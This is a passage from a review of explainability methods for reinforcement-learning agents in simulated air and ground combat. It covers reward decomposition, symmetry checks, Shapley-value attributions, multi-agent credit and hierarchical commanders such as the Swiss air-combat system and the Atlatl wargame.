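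The reward that contributes most to an action's value is sometimes also the one that decides the choice. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from an Atari game in which the agent moves left rather than moving left while firing. The agent has one reward for gophers and one for the ground. Moving left scores 0.882 for gophers and 0.683 for the ground, while moving left and firing scores 0.486 and 0.730. The gopher reward is the larger part of the chosen action's value, and it also accounts for the preference, because moving left scores 0.396 higher for gophers and only 0.047 lower for the ground. Showing that it accounts for the preference requires the values for both actions. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) calls an explanation from the chosen action's own values "shallow" and one that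 compares two actions "contrastive".

The explanation depends on which other action the fighter's choice is compared with. For a developer, the obvious one is the second-ranked action. An operator about to overrule the fighter would probably rather compare its choice with the action they had in mind. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows the values as bars so that people can make such comparisons by eye.

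### From single decisions to tactical regions

Saldiran's group ran into another difficulty with the local display. The values could change suddenly between one moment and the next, and in a dogfight nobody could keep up with them. So the researchers turned the local explanation into a global one by averaging over regions of the fight. Air combat already has names for these:

| Region | Angle between the agent's nose and the enemy | Aspect angle |
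|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 45° or less | 135° or more |
| Offensive | 90° or less, unless head-on | any |
| Neutral | more than 90° | less than 90° |
| Defensive | more than 90° | more than 90° |

The group divided each region into four quadrants, according to which side each angle opens on, giving 16 areas in total. For each area, it calculated the average share of the chosen action's expected return that came from each reward, and called the reward with the largest share dominant.

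In the first quadrant, with the aircraft 2,000 metres apart, "pointing" dominated in the head-on, offensive and defensive regions, and "behind" dominated in the neutral region. The group reads these results as preferences that a person can compare with their own. In the defensive region, a human might have preferred to get behind the enemy before trying to point at it. That "behind" dominated in the neutral region might mean that the agent is cautious when neither side has an advantage.

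These readings have the same weakness as the local display, because the shares come from the chosen action alone. They may also reflect where the aircraft already are. In the head-on region, the agent is already pointing roughly at the enemy, so it will collect pointing reward for a while under almost any order. In the neutral region, it is in the half of the sky behind the enemy, so it is already earning the behind reward. The offensive region fits the same pattern. Only the result for the defensive region, where the agent starts badly placed for both rewards, is hard to explain in this way. Averaging the differences between the chosen action and the runner-up over each region would separate the agent's preferences from the effects of its position.

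The "human operator" in these comparisons is also hypothetical. The researchers supplied the human expectations themselves and report no test with pilots.

They also drew the shares as a map, with red for pointing, green for behind and blue for distance. Where all three contribute about equally, the colours mix to white. The map is quicker to read than a table and shows variation within a region, which the averages hide, but it cannot show more than three rewards.

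### Mirror-image fights

The best use of the maps and tables doesn't depend on what "dominant" means. If every left in a fight becomes a right, nothing of tactical importance has changed. A consistent agent should give the mirrored order, and each of its forecasts should stay the same:

Q_c(s, a) = Q_c(mirror of s, mirror of a)

Any difference is a fault in what the agent has learned, whichever reward is largest. A developer can check for such a fault without a pilot, a simulated fight or the right answer for either position.

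The fighter failed the symmetry check. The first and third quadrants are mirror images, and the "behind" reward was dominant in the neutral region of both, but the shares of all three rewards differed. Colour maps for distances of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres showed the same mismatch, which was smaller when the aircraft were closer together.

The group suspects that the random starting positions made the agent's training unbalanced. This fits the distances, since training fights began with the enemy displaced by no more than 1,000 metres. The agent may have had less practice far away, where the forecasts disagreed most.

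The researchers then flew two mirror-image fights to see whether the mismatch affected behaviour. Both began in the neutral region with the aircraft 1,000 metres apart and flying at 150 metres per second, and the enemy flew in a straight line. In one fight the agent made a sharp left turn, accelerated and closed in. In the other it correctly made a sharp right turn but failed to close the distance.

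Twenty seconds into the second fight, the local display showed a conflict between expected rewards. The distance value was highest for speeding up and turning left, but the total was highest for slowing down, mainly because of the behind value, so the agent hung back. The group concludes that such a conflict when the two aircraft are so far apart points to a problem with the policy.

A conflict alone would not prove that. Designers use several rewards because they expect them to conflict at times, and a good agent will often give up some of one reward for more of another. The stronger evidence is that the enemy was distant and flying straight. The agent should have been able to catch up without losing its place behind the enemy, so it is hard to see why slowing down should have been so much better for the behind reward. The same agent did speed up in the mirror-image fight. The most likely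 cause seems to be an error in the behind network's forecast. Subtracting each reward's value for speeding up from its value for slowing down would test this by showing how much of the preference came from the behind reward and how much from the pointing reward.

The group says an explanation of this kind would have been impossible without reward decomposition. That is true of the diagnosis, but anyone watching the flight path could have seen that the agent wasn't closing in, and a single Q-value for each action would have shown that it preferred to slow down. The decomposition showed the developers which of three networks to examine, which is a real gain for someone who has to repair the agent. An operator in the middle of a fight would benefit less, because the advice to speed up would have been just as good without the decomposition.

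The group also had the agent fight itself. The aircraft began in equally good positions, but one of them kept the better attacking position until the run ended at 55 seconds, when neither could gain on the other. The agent had trained against an aircraft that moved at random, so its Q-values are averages over the future moves of that kind of opponent. Against an opponent that manoeuvres on purpose, "it expects to get behind" may still explain the agent's order, but it is a less reliable prediction of what will happen next.

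### When the forecasts are wrong

Training can distort component forecasts even when the opponent is the right one. Juozapaitis and colleagues trace one cause to an older method called hybrid reward architecture. After every step, each network corrects its estimate using the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next situation. To do this it has to assume what the agent will do next, and in the older method each network assumes whatever suits its own reward:

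new estimate of Q_c(s, a) = r_c + γ × the highest Q_c(s′, a′) for any next action a′

In a fighter, the pointing network would predict rewards as if the aircraft went on to do what is best for pointing, and the distance network as if it did what is best for distance. Because the aircraft can only do one thing at a time, the total tends to be too high, and the components are based on behavior that the agent will not follow.

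The correction is to make all the networks assume the same next action, the one with the highest total:

new estimate of Q_c(s, a) = r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest total in s′

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this rule converges to the correct value for every component, given enough experience, as long as the agent can store a separate number for each situation and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, which a fighter needs because it can face too many situations to store a number for each.

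They compared the two methods on a small grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, where they could calculate the true component values exactly. The corrected method ended up with almost no error, while the older one had large errors. In the square directly below the treasure, the older method's agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The components explained why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, and the gold network's predictions were based on the agent staying in play and going on to collect the gold. The other networks' predictions were not based on that plan, so the agent stayed where it was and got neither the treasure nor the gold.

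A faithful explanation is easy to confuse with a correct prediction. The gold forecast explained the agent's decision faithfully, because it made the agent walk into the wall, but the forecast was wrong and the gold never came. Someone debugging an agent needs the forecast that drove the decision, even if it was wrong. An operator who treats the same number as a reliable prediction of the next minute will be misled.

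*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the method with summaries of an agent's behaviour. It used the older architecture and checked in a driving game that its agents learned about as well as agents with an undivided reward. This check covered only scores, and Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that the components can be wrong even when the agent plays well.

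Saldiran's group defines each component as the return from one reward when the agent follows its overall policy, which is the right quantity to show. But the group doesn't report comparing the forecasts with what the agent went on to collect. A developer could easily do this in a simulator by starting several hundred fights from the same position, adding up the three rewards separately and comparing the averages with the three forecasts. Checking the signs of the forecasts would be even easier. In the spacecraft game, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive forecasts for rewards that could only be penalties. They traced these to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts a network's numbers during training. It had pushed some estimates slightly above zero early on, and later updates had built on the error.

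### Rewards for the actions not taken

*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward for the action the agent chose with the rewards it would have received for the other actions. The dogfight study instead compares forecasts that the agent had learned.

Their jet also flies in two dimensions. It has to find a target, enter a zone around it and shoot it, and on the way it can fight or avoid an enemy jet. The agent chooses from six actions: carry on, turn left, turn right, accelerate, decelerate and shoot. An episode ended when the jet hit the target, the enemy hit the jet, or 2,000 steps had passed. After a million training steps, the agent succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test episodes.

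The reward is a sum of twelve terms. Hitting the target earns 200 points and hitting the enemy earns 100, while failing the mission loses 1,000. Smaller terms apply at every step, such as those for being in the target zone or having the enemy in sight. Moving one unit closer to the target earns 10 points, and moving one unit away loses 25, because two separate terms penalise it. This reward is well suited to decomposition, but Kar and colleagues explain the agent's choices only by the total. They can show that shooting earned more than turning, but not whether the points came from the target, the enemy or the distance.

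Kar and colleagues' main exhibit is a six-by-six heat map of average rewards over 1,000 episodes. The diagonal cells show the average reward when the agent took the action it had chosen, and the other cells show the average if it had taken a different action. Shooting and turning left earned more than their alternatives, and the researchers conclude that these choices were optimal in the circumstances. Decelerating earned little. They also chart how often the agent chose each action. It accelerated and shot most often and rarely decelerated.

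The table's meaning depends on whether its figures are one-step rewards, which the simulator gives immediately, or returns, which sum rewards over the long run. Kar and colleagues give no formula for the cells, but their wording suggests one-step rewards. They write of "the actual rewards the agent received for each chosen action" and keep the term Q-value for the long-run sum. They also do not describe forcing an unchosen action and then letting the agent play on, which would be necessary to get a return for that action.

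The results are harder to reconcile with that. Firing hardly affects the reward at the moment of firing, because the jet earns the 200 points only when the bullet reaches its target. A turn of 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, barely changes the distance to the target within a single step. Yet both shooting and turning left show an advantage in the table. Kar and colleagues also say the figures for decelerating are low because the jet becomes vulnerable and loses fights, which would normally take more than one step. Most likely, the cells hold one-step rewards and Kar and colleagues interpret them as returns, but the published description isn't clear enough to confirm this.

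If the figures are one-step rewards, they are a poor guide to why this agent acts as it does. It chose its actions by Q-value, with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 50 steps away still counted for about 60 per cent of its full value. An agent like this will accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, so the one-step reward for an action would not show whether the action was a good choice.

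Returns would be better, but their averages could still mislead. Each cell on the diagonal covers only the situations in which the agent chose that action, and those situations differ between actions. Suppose the jet decelerates only when the enemy is close, when decelerating is worth −20 and every other action −60, and shoots only when it is safe and lined up on the target, when shooting is worth +30. The table would show decelerating as a bad action and shooting as a good one, even though decelerating was the best choice every time the agent made it.

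Comparing an action with its alternatives in the same situations avoids that problem, but the reader still learns little about any single decision. For example, an agent might shoot on 100 occasions. On 90 of them, shooting was worth 10 points and turning 2. On the other 10, shooting was worth 1 and turning 9. The averages are 9.1 for shooting and 2.7 for turning, so a reader would conclude that shooting was right. But it was clearly wrong on those 10 occasions, which are the ones an instructor or developer would most like to see.

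Kar and colleagues also compare each chosen action with the average of the others, which is too easy a test. An action worth 6 points would pass against alternatives worth 8, 2, 2, 2 and 1, because their average is 3, even though one of them is better. They describe their chart of how often the agent chose each action as covering training, when the agent took some actions at random to explore. The share of random actions started at 100 per cent and fell steadily to 10 per cent over the first 70 per cent of training. If the chart covers all of training, about two in five of its actions were random and did not reflect the agent's preferences.

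A table of this kind is useful as a rough description of the agent's overall behavior. A developer could learn from it that the agent seldom slows down, or that one of the six actions rarely earns a reward. Explaining a single decision requires averaging over chance outcomes from the same situation, not across different situations. The developer would save the simulation at that moment, force each of the six actions in turn, let the agent play on to the end many times for each, and compare the average returns, preferably split into the twelve terms. The agent's six Q-values for that moment would show the returns it had expected, and any large gap between those and the simulated averages would be worth investigating. The 175 failed episodes would be a good place to start, because the published averages combine them with the 825 successes.

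## Teams of aircraft and the weight of each input

A fighter in a team may turn away because a wingman has moved, or because another program has ordered it to escape. An explanation based only on that fighter's own rewards would then leave out part of the reason. Researchers at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano and at Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, have built simulated air battles in which both can happen. Their paper *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025), published in a NATO journal, reviews methods for explaining teams of learned agents and adapts several of them to simulated air combat. The researchers want the explanations to help with planning and with training military personnel.

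### A commander and four flying policies

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator with two types of aircraft, both based on the French Rafale and both flying at constant altitude. The first is faster, turns more tightly and carries rockets as well as a cannon. The second has only a cannon, but it reaches 4.5 km instead of 2 km and hits more often. Each type has one neural network for fighting and another for escaping, shared by all aircraft of that type. At each step, these low-level policies choose a turn of up to 90 degrees, one of nine speeds, and whether to fire.

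A high-level policy called the commander assigns tactics by giving each aircraft one of three orders: escape, attack the nearest enemy, or attack the second nearest. The order stands for up to ten steps, or until something important happens, such as the loss of an aircraft. In the first version of the system, described in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), the commander chose among three enemies. In the 2025 tests, showing it only two enemies raised its win rate from 48.2 to 63.7 per cent in 1,000 three-against-three fights. The enemy aircraft switched between fighting and escaping at random, so these tests show that the commander assigns tactics better than chance, but not how it would fare against another commander.

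Selmonaj and colleagues say that the division into levels helps explain decisions, and to some extent it does. An order such as "attack the nearest enemy" is part of the decision, since it selects both the network that flies the aircraft and the enemy that network receives data about. But "fight" is only the researchers' name for a network that they rewarded for kills, so an operator who sees it on a screen knows which network is flying the aircraft but not what the aircraft will do. The escape policy can still fire, and in some of the battles the researchers replayed, aircraft fled under the fight policy, for example when they heavily outnumbered the enemy. The researchers regard this fleeing as a possible failure and suspect too little training in lopsided fights.

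The researchers also counted the commander's orders. The best version told aircraft to fight 87 per cent of the time. The versions they compared mostly favoured the nearest enemy, though they often picked the second nearest. It was hard to say why the versions chose differently, because their choices depended on the scenario and on what the low-level policies did between orders. An instructor could use these counts to learn which orders the commander tends to give, but not which situations lead to them.

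The group has since moved to three dimensions. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) addresses imperfect awareness of the situation, among other difficulties. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the commander chooses among "attack", "engage" (get behind the enemy) and "defend", and its side wins 80 per cent of ten-against-ten fights. People can fly with or against these agents in VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. A human wingman would want to know whether "defend" reliably means that the aircraft alongside is about to leave.

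### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Below the commander's orders there is only a network that turns numbers into other numbers. For the rocket-armed fighter, the fight policy takes in 27 of them, which describe the fighter itself, one enemy and one friendly aircraft. **Feature attribution** gives each input a weight for its share in a decision. (If the input is an image, the weights become a heat map over the picture.)

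One common way to calculate the weights uses Shapley values, which date from 1953 and divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To explain an action, researchers treat the inputs as the players and the probability of the action as the proceeds. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, set out the formula for the weight of input i:

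φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i. v(C) is the probability of the action given only the inputs in C. The factorial fraction makes φᵢ an average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a fighter's policy has two inputs, the range to the enemy and the enemy's heading. The probability of firing is 0.2 with neither input known, 0.5 with only the range, 0.3 with only the heading, and 0.9 with both.

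| Order of arrival | Range adds | Heading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Range, then heading | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Heading, then range | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Range gets 0.45 and heading 0.25, which add up to the 0.7 rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The weights always add up to the whole rise. An input that never changes the result gets zero, and two inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same weight. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) lists these three properties and a fourth, which is that if a game is a weighted sum of two others, its weights are the same weighted sum of the weights in those two games. Shapley proved that no other way of sharing the rise has all four properties.

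Using Shapley values avoids a fault in Debrief, which removed facts one at a time and so would miss both of two facts if either alone was enough for an attack. Whichever fact is added first raises the probability of attack from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a weight of 0.5.

Averaging also hides whether the inputs affect the decision jointly or independently. In the firing example, range alone adds 0.3, heading alone adds 0.1, and having both adds another 0.3, which the formula splits equally between them. A policy with probabilities of 0.2 with neither input, 0.65 with range alone, 0.45 with heading alone and 0.9 with both would get exactly the same weights, although its inputs work independently. A pilot who wants to know whether the fighter would shoot on range alone needs these four probabilities, which the usual bar chart of weights leaves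 out.

The number of combinations to evaluate grows from four with two inputs to about 134 million with 27, so in practice analysts estimate the weights from a random sample of combinations.

### Where the weights mislead

A network can't run with an input missing, so the analyst usually fills the gap with values from other recorded situations and averages the results. The 0.2 in the example is therefore the average probability of firing across a collection of situations that the analyst chooses. Suppose the analyst had used only close-range fights, and the four probabilities had come out as 0.6 with neither input, 0.65 with range, 0.8 with heading and 0.9 with both. Range would then get 0.075 and heading 0.225. The policy, the situation and the shot are the same as before, but heading now looks three times as important as range. Both results are correct. The first explains why the fighter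 was more likely to fire than in an average moment of the war, and the second explains why it was more likely to fire than in an average close-range fight. If a display omits the comparison group, the operator has to guess which explanation it shows.

Filling the gaps can also create flight states that could never occur. The Swiss fight policy receives the distance between the two aircraft twice, once in the fighter's description and once in the enemy's, along with both aircraft's map positions. If the analyst varies these inputs separately, the network may receive a state in which the enemy is 2 km from the fighter but the fighter is 20 km from the enemy. The network never encountered such a state in training, so its response reveals little about how it flies. Beechey and colleagues point out that SHAP, the popular software package for these calculations, treats inputs as independent in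 this way, and that earlier researchers had applied it directly to learned policies.

The remedy is to fill gaps only with values that fit the inputs already in place, but this can give credit to inputs the network ignores. Suppose the network uses the first copy of the distance and ignores the second. Because either copy reveals the other, each raises the estimated probability of firing from 0.2 to 0.9 by itself, so they split the increase equally and each gets a weight of 0.35. Varying the copies separately would correctly give the ignored copy a weight of zero, but only by testing the network on impossible states. When inputs overlap this much, it is hard to keep the situations realistic and also credit only the inputs the network uses.

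Even a sound weight doesn't show why an input matters. Range may matter to a fighter because its shot is likely to hit, or because the enemy is close enough to shoot first, and the weight could be 0.45 in either case. Beechey and colleagues give the example of an agent driving through a city that turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, when both routes are equally short. The sign determines the turn and gets a large weight, but the agent would do just as well without it.

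They therefore calculate a second set of weights from how the return changes when the agent has to act without an input. The road sign then gets a weight of zero. They use noughts and crosses to show that weights based on the agent's value forecast are no substitute. An agent that always draws against a perfect opponent forecasts a draw in every position, so every square gets a weight of zero, even the two holding the opponent's marks that force the agent to block.

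The designers' rewards are better evidence of a decision's purpose. The Swiss commander earned 0.1 points for ordering an escape when an enemy within 5 km was pointing almost straight at an aircraft that was facing away from it. An escape order in that position fits a goal the designers set, although the commander also learned from kills and losses.

### Whose decision and whose credit

Suppose a Swiss fighter fires at the second-nearest enemy. Range may have the most weight among the fight policy's inputs, but this is the range to the enemy that the commander selected. The commander has 34 inputs of its own. They don't include ammunition, so the fighter's remaining rockets can't explain why the commander picked it. The commander also has a memory of earlier steps, and weights on its current inputs would miss whatever that memory contributed. A full explanation of why the fighter fired needs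 to cover both policies, and probably when the commander last gave an order.

In the 2025 simulator, the commander runs once for each aircraft, from that aircraft's point of view, and the aircraft cannot send each other messages. No single decision covers the fleet, although SUPSI, the Lugano institute's parent university, describes the group's explanation research as dealing with a system that manages an entire fleet. If two fighters converge on one enemy, the attack comes from two separate decisions that agree, even though an instructor would naturally call it a joint attack. Training may well have made such agreement more likely, because the critic, the network that estimates values during training, received the observations and actions of every aircraft. For the same reason, an explanation based on the critic could cite an enemy that the fighter itself had no data on.

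In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng find that most explanation methods for teams assume central control and do not account for the uncertainty that arises when each agent decides for itself. Their own method summarises the order of tasks and which agents cooperated on them, and answers users' questions.

Partial observation also limits the possible reasons for an action. The fight policy receives information about only one enemy, so no other enemy can directly influence its decisions. An instructor watching the whole map may think a fighter turned to escape a second enemy closing in from behind. If the policy was receiving information about a different aircraft, the list of inputs, even without their weights, is enough to rule out that explanation. Neither the list nor the weights can show that the policy should have taken the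 second enemy into account.

Even the people who train a team of aircraft find it difficult to divide credit for a joint result. Selmonaj and colleagues tried giving each aircraft its own reward plus half of its teammates' rewards. If a wingman earned 1.6 points for a kill, the other aircraft got 0.8, whatever it had been doing. When each aircraft kept only its own reward, the rocket-armed and cannon-only types both averaged about 1 point. Under sharing, the rocket-armed type's average rose and the cannon-only type's fell, and the team did worse in test fights than under the other two reward schemes they tried. They suspect that sharing produces "lazy" agents, which collect reward from their teammates' work.

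That is plausible, but average rewards can't establish it, because a cannon-only fighter that drew enemies away from its wingman would also score badly. The chart may also understate the gap, because each aircraft's reward includes half of what its teammate earns. In a team of two, if the aircraft individually earn a and b, their shared rewards are a + 0.5b and b + 0.5a, which differ by only half of a − b.

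Another scheme penalised an aircraft both for causing friendly fire and for being hit by it. Friendly fire became less common and draws became more common, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of caution.

Shapley values can divide credit among aircraft as well as among inputs. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a parliament has two parties with 49 seats each and one with 2. Any two of them can pass a law, so each gets a third of the credit. Similarly, if any two of three fighters could have won a battle, each would get a third, even if one of them barely fired. But, as with the baseline for an input, the analyst has to decide what a battle "without" a fighter means. The fighter could be absent, fly straight ahead or manoeuvre at random, and the enemy would respond differently in each case.

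An agent's share of the credit can also change during a fight. The method in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System* (2024) scores each agent's importance at every time step, to find agents that contribute little and agents that do so much alone that the team may not be cooperating.

Other researchers build the division of credit into training. In the simplest design, the team's Q-value is the sum of the members' Q-values, which is easy to read but leaves no room for what two agents achieve only together. A popular alternative, QMIX, combines the members' values in a neural network, which can represent teamwork but is opaque. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, use a formula that expands into separate terms for individuals and groups:

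Q_team = Σ c × (Q₁^p₁ × Q₂^p₂ × … × Qₙ^pₙ)

Each term has its own coefficient c and its own set of powers p. A term containing only Q₁ belongs to the first agent, and a term containing Q₁ × Q₂ belongs to the first pair. Listing every possible group would take about 2ⁿ terms for n agents, while the computation this formula requires grows only in proportion to n. In tests that included small StarCraft battles, the agents generally did better than those trained with nine other methods. The coefficients show how training divided credit for the team's result. They don't explain why an agent took a particular shot, because in battle each agent acts on its own Q-value without using the formula.

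### Following inputs through a battle

Weights for one moment can't show whether an agent reacts the same way throughout a fight. PEIM, short for Policy Explanation in MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning), displays each agent's recent decisions with the inputs and actions that influenced them most. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025) tested it on already trained agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which every unit has its own policy. They identified habits of single units, such as fleeing and choosing targets, and of groups, such as staying together and focusing fire on one enemy.

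A history of this kind suits an instructor better than a single set of weights, because a unit's response to the same input over several seconds is easier to understand than one shot. The group habits need more cautious interpretation, because units that each aim at the weakest enemy in range will concentrate their fire even if they do not respond to one another. Forcing one unit to switch targets and checking whether the others follow would help to show whether they are responding to one another or choosing the same target independently.

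Wai and Geng summarise what StarCraft teams do, rather than which inputs matter, by condensing their sequences of actions into a few named strategies. *MEASE*, a later paper by Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), used the summaries to play in place of the original policies and achieved 93 per cent of their performance. Few explanations are tested this rigorously, and the result shows that the summaries keep most of what makes the team effective. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful to the original policies, since a rather different strategy might also score 93 per cent. Comparing the orders that the summaries and the original policies give in the same positions would be more informative.

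The newest of these methods for aircraft is meant for a pilot who flies with a drone. In *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian network, a model of how events make other events more or less likely, to find the key decisions in the drone's flight path. They calculate Shapley values only for those decisions, so the pilot does not have to read weights for routine turns. To check the weights, they remove inputs in simulation, and they report that the results support them.

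Xiong and colleagues also rebuilt the drone's set of inputs and report that the drone performed as well as before and was easier to interpret. But the rebuilt drone has a different policy, which may make different decisions or make the same ones for different reasons, so the weight of each input would have to be recalculated.

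## Ground units under a learned commander

Some simulated ground forces also have a learned commander, but its units follow hand-written scripts. People can read both the order and the rules for carrying it out, whereas in the Swiss air battles an order activated a neural network that nobody could read. How well an order explains a scripted unit's action still depends on whether a different order would have changed that action.

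### A manager and three scripted units

Scotty Black of the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and Christian Darken of the Naval Postgraduate School describe a force of this kind in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*. The force plays Atlatl, a hexagon-based wargame the school developed for quick experiments with AI. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes the game's combat model as deterministic and deliberately simple.

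The board is a 10-by-10 grid of hexagons, with one or two cities and six or nine units on each side. The sides take turns for 40 phases. Each unit starts with 100 strength points, and a side earns a point for each point of damage it does. A unit that falls below 50 leaves the game, and the enemy scores its remaining strength points. When there is only one city, holding it earns 24 points a phase, so holding it for five phases earns more than destroying a unit.

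A learned manager commands three units but has no piece on the board. Its only order is a choice of one of 49 objective areas, each made up of a central hexagon and the two rings around it. The units then apply these rules in order:

1. If an enemy is in range, attack it.
2. Otherwise, if outside the objective area, move to the hexagon closest to it.
3. Otherwise, follow the fight routine. If the enemy is stronger, move towards the nearest city. If not, move to the hexagon with the smallest combined distance to the nearest enemy and the nearest city.

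Inside the area, a unit with several enemies in range picks its target at random, with equal chances.

The researchers compared this hybrid agent with a scripted agent, which used the fight routine across the whole board, and a learned agent, in which a neural network moved each unit directly. All three played against the scripted agent on five sets of scenarios, with 100,000 games per set.

| Agent | Mean score | Lowest and highest set |
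|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 490.0 | 13.3 and 692.1 |
| Scripted | −0.9 | −117.2 and 262.9 |
| Learned | −603.4 | −1,051.1 and −334.0 |

The published mean for the scripted agent doesn't match its five results, which average 44.8, but the hybrid came first and the learned agent last on every set. The researchers had expected the learned agent to do badly because their earlier ones could handle only boards of up to 5 by 5.

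Each set contained only ten starting positions, and the manager had trained on the same ten. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, reports that the hybrid had not yet learned to handle an unlimited supply of new ones. This matters for explanations as well as scores. If the manager sends its units north, an instructor may infer a general rule such as "attack the weaker flank", when the manager has learned only that going north works from that starting position. It would help to move a few units before the game begins and check whether the order still makes sense.

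### Tracing one unit's turn

Suppose a Blue infantry unit is two hexagons from its objective area, with no enemy next to it, and it moves north-east. The script fully explains this move. Infantry can attack only adjacent hexagons, so the unit has no target, and the north-eastern hexagon is the closest to the area.

Two turns later the unit is inside the area with two Red units beside it, one at 55 strength and one at 100. It attacks the weaker one and removes it from the game. The script ignores strength and picks its target at random, so if an analyst replayed the turn many times with fresh random numbers, Blue would attack the stronger unit about half the time. Someone watching the game would probably think Blue chose the weaker unit to finish it off.

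A unit with an enemy in range attacks regardless of its objective area, so this one would have attacked under any of the manager's 49 possible orders. The order explains neither the attack nor the choice of target, though it does help explain how the unit got there. An analyst could measure how much the order matters on any turn by running the script under all 49 orders and counting how many produce the same action. When there is nothing to attack, infantry can only stay put or enter one of six neighbouring hexagons, so the 49 orders produce at most seven different moves. Many orders must therefore produce the same move, so the move alone reveals little about which order the manager gave.

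An order can also be out of date. The manager chooses a new area only when all its surviving units have reached the old one, and a unit that meets an enemy on the way stops to attack, which delays the next order. The manager might therefore go ten turns without making a decision. An operator who sees the other two units waiting in a village while Red takes a city elsewhere might wrongly conclude that the manager had decided to hold the village. A display would need to show when the manager last chose an area and which unit it is waiting for.

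The order also affects how units fight once they arrive. Black limits each unit's information to its objective area and any targets in adjacent hexagons, so its comparison of strengths should cover only the units in that area. A Blue unit may then advance because Blue is stronger locally, even though Blue is losing the game. If the manager had chosen an area one hexagon to the east, another Red unit might have been inside it, and the same script would have turned defensive. The explanation "it advanced because Blue was stronger" would describe the script correctly but omit that the manager's choice determined which units the script counted.

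### The choice of area

The script can't explain why the manager chose that area. That choice comes from a neural network that takes in 833 numbers, arranged as a 7-by-7 summary of the board in 17 layers. The layers cover the units and their health, the terrain, the owners of the cities, the phase, the score and the areas that other managers have chosen.

The manager learned by a Q-learning method and picks the area with the highest Q-value, so showing the 49 values would give an intrinsic explanation. It would be more informative to compare the chosen area with the best one that doesn't overlap it than with the second-best area. The areas overlap so much that a hexagon near the middle of the board belongs to about nine of them. Comparing the top two would often be useless because they may be almost the same place.

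The values would also be harder to split into reasons than those of the fighter with three rewards. The manager's reward for each order is

reward = max(score − penalty, 0) × (strength now ÷ strength at the start) + final bonus

A manager's score covers its units' kills, losses and cities. It loses 25 points if another manager has the same area and gains 25 at the end of the game. The total is then multiplied by the fraction of strength its units have left. If the units score 60 points and have 240 of their 300 strength points left, the manager earns 60 × 0.8 = 48 before the end of the game, or (60 − 25) × 0.8 = 28 if another manager has the same area. Because strength multiplies everything else, there is no separate sum for losses to compare with the sum for cities.

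The formula also turns every negative result into zero. An order that loses 10 points and one that loses 200 earn the same immediate reward, and the difference affects the manager's training only through the strength it has left for later. When all the options are bad, their Q-values may therefore be close even if the units stand to lose far more under some orders than others.

Black also built a hierarchy of three learned levels, partly because it resembles military organisation and might be easier for experts to check. The hierarchy did not improve performance in initial tests. It uses what Black calls a multi-model, which holds a collection of scripted and learned behaviours. Before each action, the multi-model predicts the final score for every behaviour and runs the one with the highest prediction. On 5-by-5 boards, a multi-model of eight behaviours averaged 130.5 points, compared with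 80.3 for the best single behaviour.

The name of the selected behaviour explains a decision faithfully but in little detail. The multi-model sometimes selected behaviours that had performed poorly on their own, including one trained to go for cities, which it used for 1.9 per cent of actions. Black could not tell whether these behaviours suited the situation or the predictions were wrong. Each prediction assumes that Blue will keep the same behaviour for the rest of the game, although the multi-model can switch at the next action. The older method of reward decomposition had the same fault.

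### Orders in words

The manager in Atlatl can only specify a place. ReLeGs, which Airbus Defence and Space developed with the German armed forces, has a learned commander that writes its orders as short sentences. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues wanted a human operator to be able to read and overrule these orders during the battle (*AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language*, 2022).

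In the simulation, one side's companies try to take an area that the other side defends. Both sides have to scout for the enemy and can call in artillery and helicopters. At each time step the commander sends one sentence of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. The example in the paper is "Company 2_110 and Company 2_115 attack left comprehensive Enemy 1".

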